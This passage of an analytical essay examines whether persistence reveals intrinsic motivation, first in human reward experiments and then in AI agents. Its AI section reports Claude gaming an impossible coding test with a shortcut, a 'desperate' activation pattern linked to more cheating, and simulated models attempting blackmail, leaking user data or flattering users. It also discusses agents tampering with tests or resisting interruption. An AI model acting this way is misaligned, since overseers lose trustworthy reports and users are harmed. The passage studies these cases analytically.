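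Deci defined intrinsic motivation by a procedure for measuring it with a stopwatch. Ryan and colleagues credit this operational definition with helping to bring the concept into experimental social psychology. It appealed to researchers partly because they did not have to rely on what people said about themselves.

Once researchers recognized ego-involved persistence, they began using participants' self-reported interest to decide whether free-choice time reflected interest or pressure. This looks circular, because self-reports accurate enough to make that distinction could replace the free-choice measure, and less accurate ones could not show what it had measured.

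A related worry is that the theory becomes hard to refute. Suppose paid participants continue for as long as unpaid ones but report less interest. A critic would say that payment did not change their behaviour. A defender could answer that payment reduced their interest, but pressure kept them at the task for just as long. If the times had differed, the defender would also have counted that as support.

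Defenders of the method can reply that neither free-choice time nor self-reported interest defines intrinsic motivation, and that agreement between two flawed measures is informative when their flaws differ. A participant who exaggerates her interest to be polite does not spend longer on the puzzles as a result. Self-reports also don't need to be as accurate for the congruence check as for a direct measurement. If everyone rates the puzzles one point too high, the average is wrong but the correlation with time is unchanged.

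Their better reply is that the researchers in the 1991 experiments assigned people to ego involvement or task involvement before the puzzles began, and the theory predicted which group would stop sooner after praise. That prediction was only about how long people continued, so it could have failed regardless of what they said about their feelings. Separating new puzzles from old ones is another attempt to test the theory by behaviour, though there is little evidence for that method.

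This answers the charge of circularity for experiments that manipulate ego involvement and commit to a prediction in advance. The charge still applies when a researcher sees an unexpectedly long free-choice time, looks at the questionnaires and then decides that the participants must have been ego-involved. Much of the research on rewards was not designed with ego involvement in mind, so any reinterpretation of it is made after the fact and is weaker for that reason.

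### What a reward does to the stopwatch

Experiments on rewards compare a rewarded group with an unrewarded one. Writing Δ for the difference between the two averages, the stopwatch sum becomes:

ΔT = ΔI + ΔP + ΔV

The undermining effect is a negative ΔI. If the groups value the task equally, ΔV is zero and only pressure can distort the result. The direction of the distortion depends on which group enters the free-choice period feeling pressure to prove itself. In the invented figures below, the reward always reduces the time spent out of interest by 60 seconds.

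| Situation | Change in interest | Change in pressure | Change on the stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward makes people ego-involved and leaves them unsure how they did | −60 | +40 | −20 |
| The reward has no bearing on self-worth | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| The reward confirms that people did well, while some unrewarded people remain unsure | −60 | −40 | −100 |

In the top row, pressure keeps rewarded students working and masks part of their loss of interest, as it can after ego-involving instructions, so the published undermining effects would be too small. In the bottom row, unrewarded students who take the puzzles as a test and hear nothing about their performance may keep working, while students who won a prize for doing well stop sooner, partly because the prize reassured them. The experiment would then exaggerate the loss of interest.

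Pressure also distorts the standardized effect. Meta-analysts calculate d by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of scores, and pressure that varies from person to person increases that spread. If pressure varied as much as interest and independently of it, a true d of −0.40 would appear as about −0.28, even if pressure were equally strong in both groups.

### What 128 experiments found

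The 1999 review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, covered 128 studies and analysed free-choice time and reported interest separately. The table gives the review's results for three kinds of reward, in standard deviations.

| What the reward was for | Free-choice time | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task (engagement-contingent) | −0.40 | −0.15 |
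| Finishing the task (completion-contingent) | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing well at the task (performance-contingent) | −0.28 | No significant drop |

In the pooled results, reported interest fell less than half as much as free-choice time. If pressure had been hiding a loss of interest, reported interest should have fallen more than free-choice time. The results therefore give little sign that ego involvement has made the undermining effect look smaller than it is.

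Random error in the questionnaires could also make their effect smaller, but they would have to be very unreliable to explain the whole gap. Random error shrinks d in proportion to the square root of a measure's reliability, the share of its variation that is not noise. To shrink an effect from −0.40 to −0.15, the questionnaires would need a reliability of about .14, or even lower if the free-choice measure is noisy too. Most questionnaires are far more reliable than that. Some of the gap could arise because not every experiment used both measures. The rest suggests that rewards reduce free-choice time partly through something other than reported interest.

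Payment may shorten free-choice time partly by weakening the urge to finish a task, even if the person finds the task as interesting as before. In a 1982 experiment summarised by Ghibellini and Meier, Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala told some of their 40 students beforehand that they would be paid for taking part. These students were less likely to go back to a jigsaw puzzle after being interrupted. McGraw and Fiala thought that payment had replaced the goal of completing the puzzle with the goal of taking part.

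Performance-contingent rewards are the most likely to produce ego involvement, because they draw attention to how well a person performs. Their smaller effect on free-choice time could mean that pressure kept people working after they had lost interest, as it may have done for the losers who got $3 in Vansteenkiste and Deci's contest. It could equally mean that people took the reward as a sign that they were good at the task, which protected their interest. That would also explain why reported interest did not fall significantly. But reported enjoyment seems to follow perceived competence closely, so the questionnaires cannot easily show which explanation is right.

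### The critics of the undermining effect

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled the same literature and concluded that rewards do little harm and that teachers and employers can easily prevent what harm there is. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) called their analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Cameron and Pierce replied the same year with a new meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

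Both sides find that praise increases free-choice time and reported interest, and that expected, tangible rewards can reduce free-choice time on interesting tasks. The critics add that rewards increase free-choice time on dull tasks, so a meta-analysis that averages dull and interesting tasks will find a smaller overall effect.

The critics describe this increase as a gain in "free-choice intrinsic motivation", but extra time is least likely to come from interest when the task is dull. People may have come to think the task worthwhile, as the participants searching for dots of light apparently did, or may have felt that they ought to do more after being paid. The critics' result is good evidence that rewards need not make people abandon a dull task. To show that people became intrinsically motivated, the critics would also need to find that reported interest rose.

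Robert Eisenberger, who worked with Cameron and Pierce, argued that a reward for meeting a demanding standard can strengthen people's sense of competence and control. The confound affects this argument too, because a reward that increases free-choice time may have increased interest or may have taught people to judge themselves by the standard. Cameron's side and Deci's side both measured free-choice time, so neither can assume that a longer time shows greater interest.

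Later work on performance has moved away from the idea that rewards and interest must oppose each other. In a meta-analysis, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Free-choice time measures quantity, so researchers might learn more about why people continue by also recording how carefully they work during the free-choice period. However, the meta-analysis covered performance in general, not what people do after a reward ends.

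Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed sixty meta-analyses of self-determination theory and found broad support for it, but acknowledged gaps in the literature and limits to the method. On this question, pooling more free-choice times would help little, and researchers would do better to look at what happens during the free-choice period.

Two studies have done so. In 2009 Wiechman and Gurland reported that rewards had a polarizing effect on free-choice behaviour. An average hides this kind of result. If half of a rewarded group works for all eight minutes and the other half does nothing, the average is four minutes, the same as if everyone had worked for four minutes. Those who work throughout might be interested or ego-involved, and comparing their reported interest with that of the people who did nothing would be more informative than a single correlation for the group.

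In a dissertation, Goswami compared people's effort before a reward began and after it ended. In a 2017 article drawn from this research, Goswami and Oleg Urminsky reported that people worked less immediately after the incentive stopped, but soon returned to their earlier level or exceeded it. They attributed the dip to a wish for a break after working hard. If an experimenter leaves the room just after the last paid puzzle and returns eight minutes later, they could mistake that break for a loss of interest.

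## Introjected persistence over months and years

Longer observation keeps researchers from mistaking a short break for a loss of interest, and it might also help them tell interest from self-imposed pressure. Someone who enjoys an activity gets something out of each session, while someone who does it to feel worthy has to keep pushing herself. She can do that for an eight-minute free-choice period, but over a year she may wear out or find an easier way to feel good about herself.

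Self-determination theory roughly predicts that pressured people should look like interested people at first and later begin to leave. In a recent statement of the theory, Ntoumanis and Moller (2025) link controlled motivation, which covers both introjected and external regulation, to dropping out and poorer well-being.

### Swimmers over two seasons

Luc Pelletier and three colleagues tested this with 369 competitive swimmers in *Associations among Perceived Autonomy Support, Forms of Self-Regulation, and Persistence* (2001). The swimmers completed a questionnaire about why they swam and whether their coaches supported or controlled them. The researchers checked who was still swimming 10 and 22 months later. The table shows how each reason, measured at the start, related to staying in the sport.

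| Reason for swimming | After 10 months | After 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | More likely to stay | More likely to stay |
| Identified regulation | More likely to stay | More likely to stay |
| Introjected regulation | More likely to stay | No significant link |
| External regulation | No significant link | More likely to leave |
| No clear reason (amotivation) | More likely to leave | More likely to leave |

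Introjection therefore predicted early but not late persistence. A coach who judged the swimmers' interest by whether they came back after the first season would have mistaken some pressured swimmers for interested ones, much as Deci's observer could have done with the puzzles.

The link between introjected reasons and persistence can disappear only if swimmers with strong introjected reasons later quit at a higher rate than the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 swimmers with strong introjected reasons and 70 of 100 with weak ones are still swimming after 10 months, and that 50 of each group remain after 22 months. Between the two checks, the first group lost 30 of its 80 swimmers (38 per cent) and the second lost 20 of its 70 (29 per cent).

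The published pattern is weaker evidence for this than it looks. As with the correlations in the maze study, a significant link at one time and a nonsignificant one at another do not prove that the link changed. The result for external regulation helps because its link with staying shifted in the same direction, from none to negative. Chance is less likely to produce such a shift in two kinds of controlled motivation than in one.

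Swimming for a club also differs from a free-choice period because coaches, teammates and parents who pay the fees all give a swimmer outside reasons to turn up. The researchers asked about motives only at the start. A girl who began swimming to satisfy her family's standards might come to value the sport for herself during the first year, so her initial answers would no longer describe her motive if she were still swimming at 22 months.

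### Settings where the pressure lasts

*Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (Howard et al., 2021) pooled 344 samples with 223,209 participants and examined how each kind of motivation related to 26 outcomes. Students with stronger introjected reasons persisted more and also showed more signs of ill-being. External regulation was unrelated to persistence.

These results qualify the claim that controlled motivation leads to dropout. Researchers who study dropout often group introjected with external regulation, as *Modeling Dropout Intentions in Sports Teams* does in its review of the evidence on athletes. If introjection keeps people going and external regulation does nothing or drives them away, averaging the two obscures the effect of each.

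School may also keep the pressure going, because each exam sets a new standard and a pupil who proved herself in March has to do it again in June. Race times might have the same effect on a swimmer, but unlike most pupils, a swimmer can quit. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation.

The combination of persistence and ill-being resembles the 1991 results, but the pooled figures are only correlations between people. Feeling that she must work may make a student both hardworking and anxious, or she may have become anxious about a subject she finds difficult and then decided that she ought to work at it.

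The meta-analysis also casts doubt on using long-term persistence to identify interest. Identified regulation had an especially strong relation to persistence, whereas enjoyment and vitality were most closely related to intrinsic motivation. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) summarise the evidence in the same way. A student who is still working at a subject years later is therefore quite likely to think it important, whether or not it interests her. In the stopwatch sum, V would remain even if P fell to zero over the years.

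The evidence on exercise is mixed. *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory*, a 2012 systematic review, reports the share of samples in which each kind of motivation was associated with more exercise, with separate figures for two sets of analyses. Introjected regulation was associated with more exercise in 30 and 52 per cent of samples, identified regulation in 74 and 85 per cent, and external regulation in none. Introjection was associated with less exercise in only about one sample in twenty, and the remaining samples showed no link.

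The evidence about time is also thin for exercise. Most of the studies that favoured identified regulation over intrinsic motivation measured motives and exercise at the same time. *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory* reports that a few studies, including experiments lasting several years, found intrinsic motivation critical for exercising over the longer term, but there were too few to establish whether the effects of the two kinds of motivation diverge over time. Interest might matter more after three years at a gym than after three weeks. The school results point the other way, perhaps because students cannot stop as easily as exercisers can.

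### Cyclists in the snow

Some people keep doing an activity they love long after it has begun to harm them. In *Les Passions de l'Âme*, Vallerand, Blanchard, Koestner and colleagues (2003) define a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, finds important and spends time on. In harmonious passion, the person has freely accepted the activity as part of who she is and can put it aside when it suits her. In obsessive passion, she feels compelled to do it, because her self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on it or because she can no longer control her excitement about it.

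Unlike the students who kept at a puzzle without enjoying it, people with an obsessive passion like the activity. They feel both interest and pressure, so a questionnaire that asks whether they like it will not detect the pressure.

Vallerand and colleagues expected the two passions to sustain an activity equally well while it was good for people, but not once it became harmful. They recruited 59 recreational cyclists at two events in August and measured both passions on a seven-point scale. In February, when snow and ice make cycling in Montréal dangerous, they emailed the cyclists to ask who was still riding, and 17 were.

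They also compared 71 regular customers with 75 gamblers who had just asked the Montréal Casino to bar them. The table gives the average scores from both studies.

| Group | Obsessive passion | Harmonious passion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists who rode through the winter | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Cyclists who stopped for the winter | 2.83 | 5.47 |
| Gamblers who had themselves barred | 5.12 | 2.78 |
| Regular gamblers | 2.93 | 3.20 |

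In August the two groups of cyclists had been riding almost the same amount, 9.71 and 9.64 hours a week. Riding in winter, however, correlated .49 with obsessive passion and .04 with harmonious passion. With 59 people, the plausible ranges for these correlations are about .27 to .66 and −.22 to .29, so the difference between them is much more secure than the differences in the maze and Happy Cubes studies.

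Introjected reasons seemed to matter less to the swimmers over time. The cyclists who felt compelled to ride lasted longer, while those with a harmonious passion and little compulsion tended to stop riding. A researcher who knows only that someone has continued for a long time therefore cannot tell whether this is evidence for interest or against it. She needs to know what harm or sacrifice the activity involved for that person by then.

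Obsessive passion is an imperfect proxy for introjection, though. Vallerand and colleagues hypothesize that obsessive people persist because their self-worth depends on the activity, but they leave testing this to later research. By their own definition, uncontrollable excitement can also produce obsessive passion, so a winter cyclist might ride for the thrill with no thought of her self-worth. Some cyclists may have needed the bicycle to get to work.

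The scale also comes close to asking about persistence directly. It includes the statement "I cannot live without it" and one about an urge too strong to resist. Cyclists who agree in August that they cannot help cycling would be expected to be more likely to be cycling in February. Vallerand and colleagues dropped four statements that seemed to describe outcomes and got the same results, but they kept the statements about the urge. Classifying the cyclists by their passion scores correctly placed 14 of the winter riders (82.4 per cent) and 32 of the others (76.2 per cent), but 10 of the 24 cyclists classed as winter riders had stopped.

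The evidence from the gamblers is weaker. They rated from memory how they had felt about gambling before deciding to quit, and people who have just asked a casino to bar them have good reason to remember their gambling as a compulsion. The barred group was also trying to stop, so it is not a simple example of persistence.

Another study followed 205 young football players in Québec from August to November. Obsessive passion predicted an increase in negative feelings over the season, and harmonious passion predicted an increase in positive feelings. Players with more obsessive passion were also slightly more set on returning the next year, but the effect was only marginally significant (β = .12). Introjected regulation, measured separately with the usual scale, did not predict players' intentions to return (β = .05), even though the researchers explain obsessive passion partly by self-worth.

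### Pride and shame

That measure may combine motives that work differently. A person can push herself in order to feel proud or to avoid feeling ashamed. Assor, Vansteenkiste and Kaplan (2009), in *Identified Versus Introjected Approach and Introjected Avoidance Motivations in School and in Sports*, separated the two in studies of 1,222 children and adolescents. They define introjected approach motivation as the pursuit of high self-worth and introjected avoidance motivation as the effort to escape low self-worth.

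The young people did distinguish between avoiding shame and seeking pride. Those who mainly wanted to avoid shame felt and performed worse than those who sought pride, but identified motivation was associated with much better results than either. Seeking pride brought no benefit even to those who also scored high on identified motivation. This is evidence against the view that introjection's poor results come from shame and that wanting to be proud of oneself is harmless.

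The study compared feelings and performance, so it does not show which form lasts longer. Among people who had not been praised in Rawsthorne and Elliot's pooled experiments, those hoping to do well persisted longer than those trying not to do badly, which hints at an answer. By analogy, a swimmer who seeks pride may stay as long as she can imagine a better race, while one who dreads shame might quit when she starts losing. But quitting can also be shameful, particularly for a child whose parents swam, and that shame might keep her swimming for years.

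Common questionnaires cannot show the difference. The introjected scale for schoolchildren in *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* has nine statements that children rate from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true). Four concern shame or feeling bad about oneself, and one concerns pride. The other four concern wanting teachers to think the child is a good student or classmates to think the child is smart.

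A child who gives the four shame statements a 4 and everything else a 1 scores 21 points, an average of 2.33. A child who does the same with the four statements about other people's opinions gets the same average. The first child may keep working when alone, but the second has little reason to when there is nobody to impress. A child moved only by pride averages 1.33 and barely counts as introjected on this scale. If children on such a scale differ this much in how long they persist, a weak average link between introjection and persistence would not be surprising.

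Some researchers reduce the answers further to a single number, the Relative Autonomy Index, which is twice the intrinsic score plus the identified score, minus the introjected score, minus twice the external score. A child who rates every reason 1 and a child who rates every reason 4 both get 0. The index measures the balance between kinds of motivation, not their combined strength, so a child about to quit could get the same score as one with several reasons to stay.

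### Duration as a test

Unlike reported interest and the choice of puzzles, duration is not a general test for ego-involved persistence. Pressure can fade, as it may have among the swimmers, or keep people going after it would be sensible to stop, as it seems to have among the cyclists. A person who simply values the activity may also continue as long as anyone. A long record does rule out some explanations that a free-choice period cannot, such as politeness towards the experimenter or having a few idle minutes to fill.

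Persistence over months is more informative if conditions change partway through. The cyclists behaved alike until winter, when some kept riding and others stopped. A laboratory version would let people settle into an activity, then make it unpleasant or pointless and record who adjusts. This still would not prove that the people who carry on are protecting their self-worth, since Lalande (2015), like Vallerand and colleagues, describes obsessive passion as an uncontrollable urge towards something a person loves. But it would separate flexible from rigid persistence, which is closer to the distinction researchers want than how many months people persist.

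Taking the activity away may be an even quicker test. In a survey of 539 college students, Vallerand and colleagues found that distress at being kept from a favourite activity correlated .55 with obsessive passion and −.04 with harmonious passion, controlling for the other type of passion in each case. Time and energy spent on the activity were related to both types. The students described how they usually feel, without having the activity taken away, but an experimenter could remove the puzzles after a few minutes and ask participants how they feel.

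*Predictors of Persistent Participation in Youth Sport*, a 2022 meta-analysis, included 12 longitudinal studies that lasted 8 to 24 months, with an average of 14. Many would therefore have ended before the point at which Pelletier and colleagues found that introjection no longer predicted staying. The studies coded each athlete as 1 for staying or 0 for dropping out, so a swimmer who trained every morning counted the same as one who barely turned up.

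A researcher also needs about 290 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 80 and 70 per cent staying. Some people leave for reasons unrelated to motivation, such as an injury or a family move. If 15 per cent of each group do so, the gap shrinks to 68 against 59.5 per cent, and the researcher needs about 500 people in each group. The cycling study needed only 59 people and two contacts six months apart, largely because the weather provided the change in conditions.

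## The argument from persistence to goals in AI systems

Two AI systems can keep at a task equally long for different reasons, which makes it hard to infer their goals from persistence alone. Most of the systems at issue are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text, and an agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many steps in a row with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents sometimes continue after they appear to have done what the user asked, or do things that nobody asked for, and observers may conclude that they have goals of their own.

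*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, holds that "AI agents already promote goals of their own." It cites a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their dangerous ideas, as well as simulations in which leading models attempted blackmail or tried to leak sensitive user information. It adds that no human explicitly trained the systems to do these things or requested them. Deci's observer reasoned in much the same way about a student who kept working on the Soma cube when nobody was paying for it.

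### From "still going" to "wants it"

In steps, the argument runs:

1. An AI system keeps pursuing something after the instruction or reward that set it going has ended.
2. Nothing outside the system explains why it continues.
3. So something inside the system explains it.
4. So the system wants the thing it is pursuing.

Line 4 does not follow from line 3. A student who is trying to prove herself satisfies the first three lines, because the payment has ended, nobody is watching, and the pressure that keeps her working is her own. But she wants evidence that she is clever, and she would drop the puzzles if she got it some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes intrinsic desires, for things a person wants at least partly for themselves, from instrumental desires, for things she wants only as a means. The student's desire to solve the puzzles is instrumental.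 Anyone who credits an AI system with a goal of its own because it persists needs to show that its desire is intrinsic.

Line 1 is also harder to establish for a model than for a student. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring normally stops before release, and the weights then stay fixed. In that sense, everything a released model does happens after the reward has ended, and its whole deployment would count as a free-choice period. But Deci's students knew the payment was over and could change what they did, whereas a model's trained tendencies remain in its weights whatever anyone tells it about the scoring.

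### What could remain inside an agent

At least four things could do in an agent what self-worth does in the student. One involves the model's context, the text it works from when it produces its next words, which includes the user's request, any instructions from the developer and a record of the work so far.

| What remains | How it keeps the agent working | What should end the persistence |
|---|---|---|
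| Training that rewarded finishing tasks and scoring well | The weights make another attempt the likely next step | Signs that the task is complete or the score final; for the tendency itself, further training |
| An instruction still in the context | The model processes the request again at every step | Deleting the instruction or clearly cancelling it |
| A learned role as a diligent assistant | The model does what such a character would do | A different role, or a situation in which a diligent assistant would stop |
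| A habit of checking work against a standard | Each failed check leads to another attempt | A passing check, or the removal of the standard |

The flattery example in *How to Count AIs* contains a contingency of the first kind. According to the paper, ChatGPT had learned that positive responses to users earned reward. Nobody requested the flattery, but that does not show that the system wanted to flatter.

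Developers also have good reason to train persistence in general. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence as a capability, alongside dexterity and adaptability, and hypothesizes that these underlie success on long tasks. An agent with that skill would keep at almost anything, so its persistence at one task would reveal little about that task. When a model stops also depends on what it learned in training. A model that learned to finish things should stop when the work is done, even if nobody has scored it, whereas one that learned to score well should stop when told the score is final, even if the work is half done.

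An instruction in the context is easier to remove, provided the observer knows about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are language agents. One agent invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party and asked what activities they would like. Its initial description gave it the goal of planning the party, and the software passed that goal to the model when the model planned the agent's day. A visitor who saw only the invitations might think the agent was fond of parties. Users of commercial agents are often in the same position, since they may not see the developer's instructions.

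The role is harder to remove because it isn't written down in any one place. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. A character that is a conscientious assistant may tidy up code the user never mentioned. Cancelling one request would not change the character, but changing its description can, and a single word may be enough. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told models that they were either "skilled" or "world-class" at a writing task. Other models, judging the texts blind, preferred the "world-class" version in about 61 per cent of the comparisons they could decide.

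AI systems that check their work against a standard are the closest parallel to the student. Coding agents, for example, write a program, run tests on it and try again when the tests fail, as their developers intend. If the tests are impossible to pass, an agent may continue until it runs out of time or money, as a student who keeps failing may continue until the experimenter returns.

These contingencies can also act together. An agent that continues after a researcher deletes its instructions may still be acting as the assistant, and one that continues in a different role may still be facing a failed test. Removing the contingencies one at a time shows only which ones the agent can persist without. For the argument from persistence to work, a researcher would have to remove all of them at once, but no one has a complete list.

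### Ego involvement without an ego

If an agent keeps trying after a failed test, one could claim that it is ego-involved in the psychologists' sense, which requires a sense of its own worth and feelings about that worth. One could also make a functional claim, about behaviour only, that its persistence depends on how its performance is judged rather than on the task.

The functional claim can be stated precisely using T(x, v), the number of steps an agent takes on task x after receiving verdict v when nothing requires it to continue. Persistence follows the verdict if T(x, fail) is much larger than T(x, pass) on every task, and T changes little between tasks when the verdict is the same. This is true of an agent that takes 40 further steps after a fail and two after a pass, whether it is sorting files or proving theorems.

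That pattern is not quite enough, because an agent whose goal was working code would also stop after a pass, which is normally good evidence that the code works. To distinguish this agent from one that follows the tests' verdict, a researcher has to create a case where the verdict is wrong, for instance by letting the tests pass a program with a visible fault. The agent whose goal is working code should repair the fault, and the one that follows the verdict should stop.

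The Decoder describes a test in which something like this separation occurred. Claude had to write code that summed a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. After several failures, it noticed that all the test cases shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed them without solving the general problem. A person trying to prove herself might get little comfort from passing that way, so the functional version of ego involvement can lead to behaviour that ego involvement proper would discourage.

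*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the adding task, a pattern of internal activity labelled "desperate" grew stronger as the model's attempts failed. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more, while strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. These findings make it tempting to attribute feelings to the agent as well.

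*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the pattern may represent the model's situation rather than an emotion. The model is stuck with no workable path, and in the text it learned from, people in that situation are often desperate. Artificially strengthening the pattern does not settle which reading is right, since a model that represents its position as hopeless might also turn to shortcuts. The functional claim does not depend on the answer, because on both readings failure changes what the model does next. But even the emotional reading would not establish ego involvement, because desperation about a deadline is different from shame about oneself.

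### What a desire is

Whether a persistent agent wants anything depends partly on what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that a person desires something if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires in a similarly undemanding way, as representations of a state to be achieved, and concludes that there is good reason to ascribe them to many AI systems.

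Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner in Smallville has a desire on both the dispositional theory and interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if its behaviour makes good sense on the assumption that it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism does not require consciousness. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, then, it doesn't matter that the researchers wrote the goal into the agent's description. They take the sentence in its memory to be the best candidate for the desire.

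The dispositional theory of desire helps the argument from persistence less than it seems to. A disposition covers what someone would do in many circumstances, and a free-choice period tests only one of them. The student who works on the puzzles for eight minutes is disposed to leave as soon as someone praises her, so on the dispositional theory she wants to be thought clever. The theory makes it easy to say that an agent wants something but leaves open what the agent wants.

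Critics also point out that the crudest form of the theory, which leaves out belief, implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps rerunning a test it has already passed may have a tendency to do so without a desire to.

On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A released model with fixed weights does little or no such learning, so its persistence would not be a sign of desire. The theory might apply during training, but the score drives the learning then, which makes the score a better candidate than the task for what the model desires. A defender could reply that models also adapt to feedback within a conversation, though it is unclear whether that counts as reward-based learning.

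Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make one exception to their conclusion. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system without conscious experience would have no desires. Psychologists define intrinsic motivation in a similar way, as requiring interest or enjoyment. An agent that has desires in the dispositional sense may therefore still lack intrinsic motivation, which is what the free-choice measure was meant to detect.

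Harry Frankfurt's work bears more on whether a desire is one's own. He holds that the ability to form desires about one's desires is what makes someone a person. The student may want to prove herself and also wish that she did not care, much as people with introjected reasons experience them as demands. By this test, an agent's goal would be its own only if the agent in some sense wanted to have it. A model can easily generate a sentence stating that it wants its goal, but the training that gave it the goal may also have taught it to approve of the goal.

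Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful than Goldstein was with Kirk-Giannini. They accept that it is natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs and desires. But the user's prompt sets its objectives, which makes those desires "parasitic on explicit instructions", and each session typically starts without memory of the last. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can change what a model does. One possible answer is that each session creates a separate agent with its own desires, and another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the changes. If the second answer is right, an agent that plays chess for hours does so to win approval, and its persistence is not evidence of interest in chess.

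Experiments on models' preferences have had mixed results. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with about 94 per cent accuracy. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of 48.7 to 53.6. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text in 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

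*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that consistent choices are no evidence of preferences that motivate. The accompanying post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, suggests assuming by default that models have no desires. A reader objected that the models could probably tell that the sponsor was invented. The reply was that harmful outcomes, such as funding bioweapons research, did make the texts worse in the same set-up. That is a fair answer, though models may have learned to react to any mention of such harms, real or not.

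One of the prompts that improved the writing told the model that "your professional reputation depends on it". This is close to what Ryan told his students about creative intelligence. With a model, however, nobody can tell whether the sentence raises the stakes or is just an instruction to write well.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, give more support to the idea that models want things. They asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100, and in separate sessions the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Threats of punishment and appeals to guilt raised the ratings, as promises of money did, but did not reliably improve the work. Zhou and Ackerman's post offers another explanation for why ratings match choices, that a model's rating may be a prediction of how well it will do. In Nahum and colleagues'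 data, ratings of interest, challenge and value formed one factor and ratings of mastery and fear formed another, and the two factors correlated at .66. Reported enjoyment and perceived competence are similarly hard to separate in people.

### Three objections

The gap between line 3 and line 4 does not depend on self-esteem. It exists whenever something inside a system other than a desire for the task could keep it going, and an old instruction or a failed test can do that in a system with no feelings. One objection is that AI systems have no self-esteem, so a theory about guilt and shame cannot apply to them. This is probably right about ego involvement itself, and it limits what we can borrow from the human experiments. For example, checking whether persistence matches reported enjoyment makes little sense for a system that may enjoy nothing. The size of the effect is uncertain even in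 people, and it doesn't carry over to AI systems.

A safety researcher might object that an introjected goal is still a goal. An agent that resists interruption because it has not yet passed a test does the same damage as one that loves its work, and the winter cyclists show that people can persist compulsively after it stops being sensible. The dispositional theory also counts "I must succeed" as a goal. The objection is sound against anyone who calls such persistence harmless because the agent does not "really" want the task.

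The distinction still matters because the two kinds of agent are dangerous in different ways. An agent that seeks a passing verdict can be expected to stop when it gets one, and may tamper with the test to get it. An agent that pursues the task itself would have less reason to tamper, but a pass would not stop it. Someone who mistook the first kind for the second might protect the files the agent was working on but not the test.

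The third objection is that all of a model's goals come from training, so calling some of them "its own" distinguishes nothing. But if origin were the test, people would have no goals of their own either, since they get their desires from evolution, upbringing and other people. The schoolgirl who wants to be a veterinarian, for example, may have got the idea from her parents. Self-determination theory does not use that test. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), which studied personal goals that a language model had written for people, points out that a goal from outside can become a person's own through internalization, although its participants mostly had not internalized theirs after two weeks.

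*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a different contrast, in which all autonomous systems pursue the goals they start with but only agents proper develop new ones along the way. Taken literally, this criterion is too easy to meet. A coding agent that decides to find a missing file has a new goal, even though finding the file is only a means to finishing the program. The contrast becomes useful if the agent keeps looking for the file after the program no longer needs it.

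A better contrast here is between goals that depend on a removable contingency and goals that do not. Suppose an agent kept pursuing something after researchers had deleted the instruction, changed the role, given it a passing verdict and started a new session. Only its training would be left to explain the persistence, much as only her upbringing might explain why a grown woman still loves puzzles. The agent would then want the thing according to the dispositional theory, but it still might not according to Schroeder's theory or Frankfurt's.

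## Persistence experiments on AI agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave AI agents some freedom to choose, continue or stop, but none removed every reason an agent might have to continue. Four questions help to judge what each study shows about an agent's goals. Had the outside reason to continue ended before the researchers began measuring? Were some agents told they had done well and others that they had done badly? Could an agent choose between new tasks and tasks it had failed? Did its self-reports match its behaviour?

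### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models from four companies a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model ran three times, for ten cycles each time, and could store notes between cycles and send messages to a human operator.

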